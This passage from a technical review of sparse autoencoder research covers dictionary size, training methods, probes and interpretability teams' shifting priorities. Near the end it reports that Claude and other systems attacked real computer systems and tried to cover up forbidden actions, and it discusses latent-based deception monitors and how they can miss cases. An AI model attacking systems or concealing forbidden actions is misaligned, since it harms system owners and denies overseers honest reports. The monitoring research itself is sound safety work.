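| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The original classifier scored 24.4%, and one trained on balanced data scored 91.9%. At full size, the specialised SAE's advantage of 12.5 percentage points nearly disappeared after retraining. Much more of the advantage remained for the smaller dictionary, which had lost most of its latents. Gender is a very common concept, so the experiment mainly shows that a little retrieved text can adapt a dictionary to biographies.

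*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues for training SAEs on a single domain from the start. Its SAEs for medical text had more specific and interpretable latents than the medical ones in Gemma Scope. Because its SAEs left little variance unexplained, the paper also concludes that a reasonably sized dictionary can learn every feature a domain requires. This conclusion is too strong, because very rare features barely affect explained variance in medical text either.

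### Giving badly reconstructed activations more weight

Even in retrieved text, the average loss favours common features. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried a tilted loss, which replaces the average over a batch of N activations with

(1/t) × log[(e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N]

Here Lᵢ is the usual SAE loss on activation i, and t is the tilt. When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose 99 activations have a loss of 0.2 and one has a loss of 0.5. That one activation receives 1% of the weight in an ordinary training step, 17% with t = 10, and 99% with t = 30.

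The tilt can multiply an activation's weight by at most the batch size, and it cannot supply missing examples. With batches of 4,096, a feature active on one token in ten million appears in about one batch in 2,400. The tilt also gives more weight to any activation the SAE reconstructs badly, which may just be unusually large or noisy and contain no rare concept.

In an SAE with 64 latents that used activations from a tiny model trained on children's stories, an extreme tilt of one billion reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. In the physics SAEs, a higher tilt led to latents for more of the rare tokens. It also made written descriptions of those latents better at predicting their activity, whereas retrieval alone had not improved the descriptions.

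However, the tilted latents tended to fire on a wider range of tokens. Muhamed and colleagues see this as a trade-off in which the SAE detects more rare cases but gives less precise control over individual concepts. High tilts can also slow training and make it numerically unstable.

### Selecting varied activations

Farthest-point sampling looks for unusual activations without seed text by repeatedly adding the activation farthest from those already selected. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh and colleagues compared it with random selection at the same data budgets. Farthest-point sampling produced higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of the matched comparisons.

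Farthest-point sampling gave worse reconstruction than random selection, especially at small budgets. For example, a ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents trained on 5 million Gemma-2-2B activations recovered 98.5% of the loss with farthest-point sampling and 99.3% with random selection. Random selection also did better on the tests of targeted changes to the model, except for some of the unlearning tests.

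Large activations are far from most others, so farthest-point sampling picks too many of them. The 5 million activations it selected were on average 29% larger than those in the full stream, and the 50 million it selected at the largest budget were 19% larger. A rare feature has little effect on distance. Suppose two activations each have 80 active features of equal strength, with none in common and all nearly perpendicular. Adding a rare feature of the same strength to one of them increases the distance by only 0.3%.

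This method therefore seems poor at finding rare concepts, although Ghosh and colleagues did not directly measure how well it covers them. It also saves little language model compute, because the model still has to process the full stream of text.

### Adding to an existing dictionary

Continuing to train a general SAE on new text can damage the latents it already has. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) avoids this by freezing the old SAE and training a second one on text from the new domain. The second SAE learns to reconstruct the old one's error, x − x̂₁, where x is an activation and x̂₁ is the old SAE's reconstruction of it. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs.

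This should reduce the number of examples needed to learn a rare feature, because the first SAE has already removed much of the interference. The new latents also face less competition from common features that the first SAE reconstructs well. But they still compete with everything it reconstructs badly, including the dense structure and distortion that Engels and colleagues studied.

Freezing the old latents also preserves their mistakes. If a frozen latent has absorbed part of a correlated feature through hedging, it keeps that part even after the feature gets its own latent. The second SAE then has to correct the first SAE's output as well as learn new features.

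*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the idea to a chain of SAEs, each trained on what the previous ones missed. Combining SAEs from different random starts would produce many duplicate latents, because separate runs learn some of the same features. A chain is slower to train and use, because its SAEs must be trained and run in order. It also uses more latents per token: three SAEs, each with an L0 of 50, together use 150.

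### Gradients and experts

Templeton and colleagues suggested two ways to make very large dictionaries practical. SAEs could learn rare features from less data, perhaps using gradients. They could also use less compute per latent with a mixture of experts, a design that runs only a small part of a large network on each input.

A gradient measures how much the model's output would change if the activation changed slightly. Gradients help identify weak but influential features, which an ordinary SAE tends to neglect. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added gradients to the TopK rule for choosing the k active latents. At the same sparsity, replacing the language model's activations with the output of these SAEs changed its performance less. Their latents also steered the model more effectively on average.

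Using gradients mainly helps with weak features, but a rare feature can be strong. If a feature changes the model's behaviour on one token in ten million, the training data still contains only one example of it per ten million tokens. Computing the gradients also adds a backward pass through the model's later layers.

In a mixture-of-experts SAE, a small router sends each activation to one of many smaller SAEs. With 128 experts of 8,192 latents each, the whole dictionary has about a million latents, but each activation passes through only 8,192 of them. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced one such design.

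Saving compute this way may require more data. If the router spreads a feature's 1,000 occurrences evenly over ten experts, each expert sees only 100 examples, and its error is about three times as large. The dictionary also has ten latents for one feature. A good router would send most of the occurrences to the same expert, and *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) presents designs meant to make experts more diverse and specialised.

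### A million latents on one GPU

Memory is often the first limit on dictionary size. A dictionary of 1,048,576 latents for Gemma-2-2B has 4.8 billion weights. Training stores four numbers per weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages for the Adam optimiser. At 32 bits per number, these take up 72 GiB of the 79 GiB available on an H100 GPU, not counting activations.

*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how to train such a dictionary on a single H100. The method stores the weights in 16 bits and the running averages in 8 bits, and recomputes the largest intermediate results in pieces instead of storing them. With the language model on the same GPU, training used 56.5 GiB of memory and took 0.78 seconds per batch of 4,096 activations.

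The demonstration lasted only 200 batches, so the quality of a fully trained dictionary of this size is unknown. Good reconstruction may require 1.3 billion unique activations. At the demonstration's speed, each pass over them would take about three days, and collecting 7,900 examples of a feature active on one token in a million would take about two and a half weeks.

Goodfire tested lower precision on dictionaries of 32,768 latents, each trained on 500 million tokens. Storing the running averages in 8 bits made no detectable difference to how well a few latents could identify concepts. But the reconstruction error was 23 times that of a full-precision SAE on tokens at the start of a sequence. Goodfire had excluded these tokens from training, and their activations are about 14 times the usual size. Rounding the running averages up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve their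 expected value, reduced the error to 2.1 times that of the full-precision SAE and increased training time by 1.6%.

These tokens are unusual because their activations are large, and excluded tokens with small activations showed no such problem. The result therefore does not show that low precision harms latents for rare concepts. Low precision could harm these latents if rounding erased the small updates they receive. In a JumpReLU SAE, rounding did erase most updates to the learned thresholds, and the average number of active latents rose from 17 to 70.

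### Labelled examples instead of a dictionary

A researcher who already knows the concept may be able to use a linear probe instead of a dictionary. A probe needs only labelled examples with and without the concept. The averaging calculation applies here too, so 40 examples give a rough direction whether an SAE or a probe learns from them. But the researcher can write or collect the examples instead of waiting for them to appear in billions of tokens. Pairing each example with a similar text that lacks the concept also cancels much of the interference.

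In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review two large comparisons from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers based on SAE latents did no better than those based on raw activations, even with few labels, unbalanced classes or labelling errors. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that logistic regression on raw activations and asking a language model both detected them better than the SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than the SAE for steering.

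The 2026 results are similar, including those for the lie detectors in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. Goodfire reports that probes on Gemma's raw activations scored 0.926 on average, compared with 0.775 to 0.792 for probes on SAE latents, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap exaggerates the SAE's disadvantage because the SAE probes could use at most five latents, while the raw-activation probes used the whole activation.

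An SAE's code cannot contain more information about an activation than the activation itself, which gives probes trained on raw activations an advantage when labels are plentiful. A dictionary may still help when there are only a few examples. For several concepts, Templeton and colleagues built a probe from the same few prompts they had used to find a latent, subtracting the activations without the concept from those with it. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them most. Most of the directions also failed to steer Claude as expected, including some for concepts where steering with the latent had worked.

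The averaging calculation predicts this, because with five examples and 80 active features, the estimated direction has a cosine of only about 0.24 with the true one. The SAE had already learned the concept's direction from many more occurrences, so the prompts were needed only to identify the latent. The SAE loses this advantage if the concept was too rare in its training data to get a latent.

### Searching for unknown concepts

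Peng and colleagues argue that the comparisons with probes test SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In detection, steering and unlearning, someone specifies the concept in advance. They think SAEs are most useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept to look for, because an SAE produces a list of candidates without labelled data.

In one example, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the latents that best predicted how many readers each headline attracted, and had a language model describe those latents. The descriptions became hypotheses, such as that headlines about surprising events attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models. In another example, researchers found that latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before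 a model began the second line of a couplet, which suggested that the model planned its rhymes.

An unreliable latent also does less harm when researchers use it to generate hypotheses than when they use it to monitor for deception. Once researchers have used it to find a concept, they can label texts for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the latent. A deception monitor still depends on the latent, so it fails on every case the latent misses.

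Rare concepts are a problem for this argument. An SAE needs a latent for a concept to discover it, and an ordinary corpus may not contain enough examples to learn one. Researchers can add examples, as Anthropic did with text about biological weapons, but only if they know roughly what to look for. If the concept is already that well defined, a probe trained on the same examples may take less compute and be more accurate.

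Specialised dictionaries are most useful when a researcher knows where to look but not exactly what is there. Muhamed and colleagues did not have to list the physics terms they hoped to find. Similarly, an auditor could collect conversations in which a model had a reason to mislead its user, without specifying how it might do so. If these made up 1% of all conversations and included half of the deceptive ones, deception would be 50 times as common in the selection as in conversations overall. However, the selection might miss a form of deception that the auditor had not thought of, and collecting more conversations of the same kind would not add it.

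Tilted losses and second SAEs trained on errors require less foresight because they focus on poorly reconstructed activations. But most of these activations may be unrelated to any rare or important concept. Researchers would also have to search the new latents without knowing what the right one looks like.

### The cost of a complete dictionary

Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model had, which they called untenable without far more efficient algorithms. A rough calculation supports them. Learning a billion features at 1,000 occurrences each takes a trillion activations, and with d = 4,096, training the SAE takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations for a single layer. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³, roughly a seventieth as much. Even with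 the sixfold saving from Gao and colleagues' software, training the dictionary would take more than ten times as much compute as training the model.

Two of the largest interpretability teams have since moved away from complete decomposition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems and measure progress by experiment. The team had already made SAE research a lower priority after the poor results on known concepts.

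In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and explain how these produce behaviour. It now concentrates more on research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down. Lindsey's reasons include that newer models can do more reasoning without putting it into words, so reading their output may reveal less. Lindsey also says that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators need to know what the models were thinking.

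Lindsey also writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, whereas translating activations into text looks more tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, though they are not reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The teams judged that other work would help sooner, but none of this shows that larger dictionaries would fail to find rarer concepts.

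Some researchers now question whether a separate dictionary is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B almost fully account for how it makes verbs agree with their subjects. Explanations based on SAE latents were no more compact. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) goes further, arguing that researchers can understand most neurons without first untangling them.

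Neurons can be studied without training a dictionary, but identifying their rare functions still takes data. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to Colorado and, more rarely, to tornadoes. A researcher who examined only a small sample of text could miss the tornado response.

The argument for large dictionaries is that they can be reused. Templeton and colleagues point out that an SAE has to be trained only once to yield millions of latents, and that finding a relevant one often takes only a few prompts. They had not expected the internal-conflict latent to matter in the forgotten-word test, so they would not have trained a probe for it. However, that latent and several others used in their safety experiments came from their smallest dictionary.

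There is less evidence that additional latents justify the extra training they require. Peng and colleagues defend SAEs as a tool for discovery but do not argue that dictionaries need to be very large. In Goodfire's tests, increasing the dictionary from 32,768 to 524,288 latents did not improve probing scores. The benchmark's 113 tasks were not chosen for rarity, so it could easily miss a benefit confined to rare concepts.
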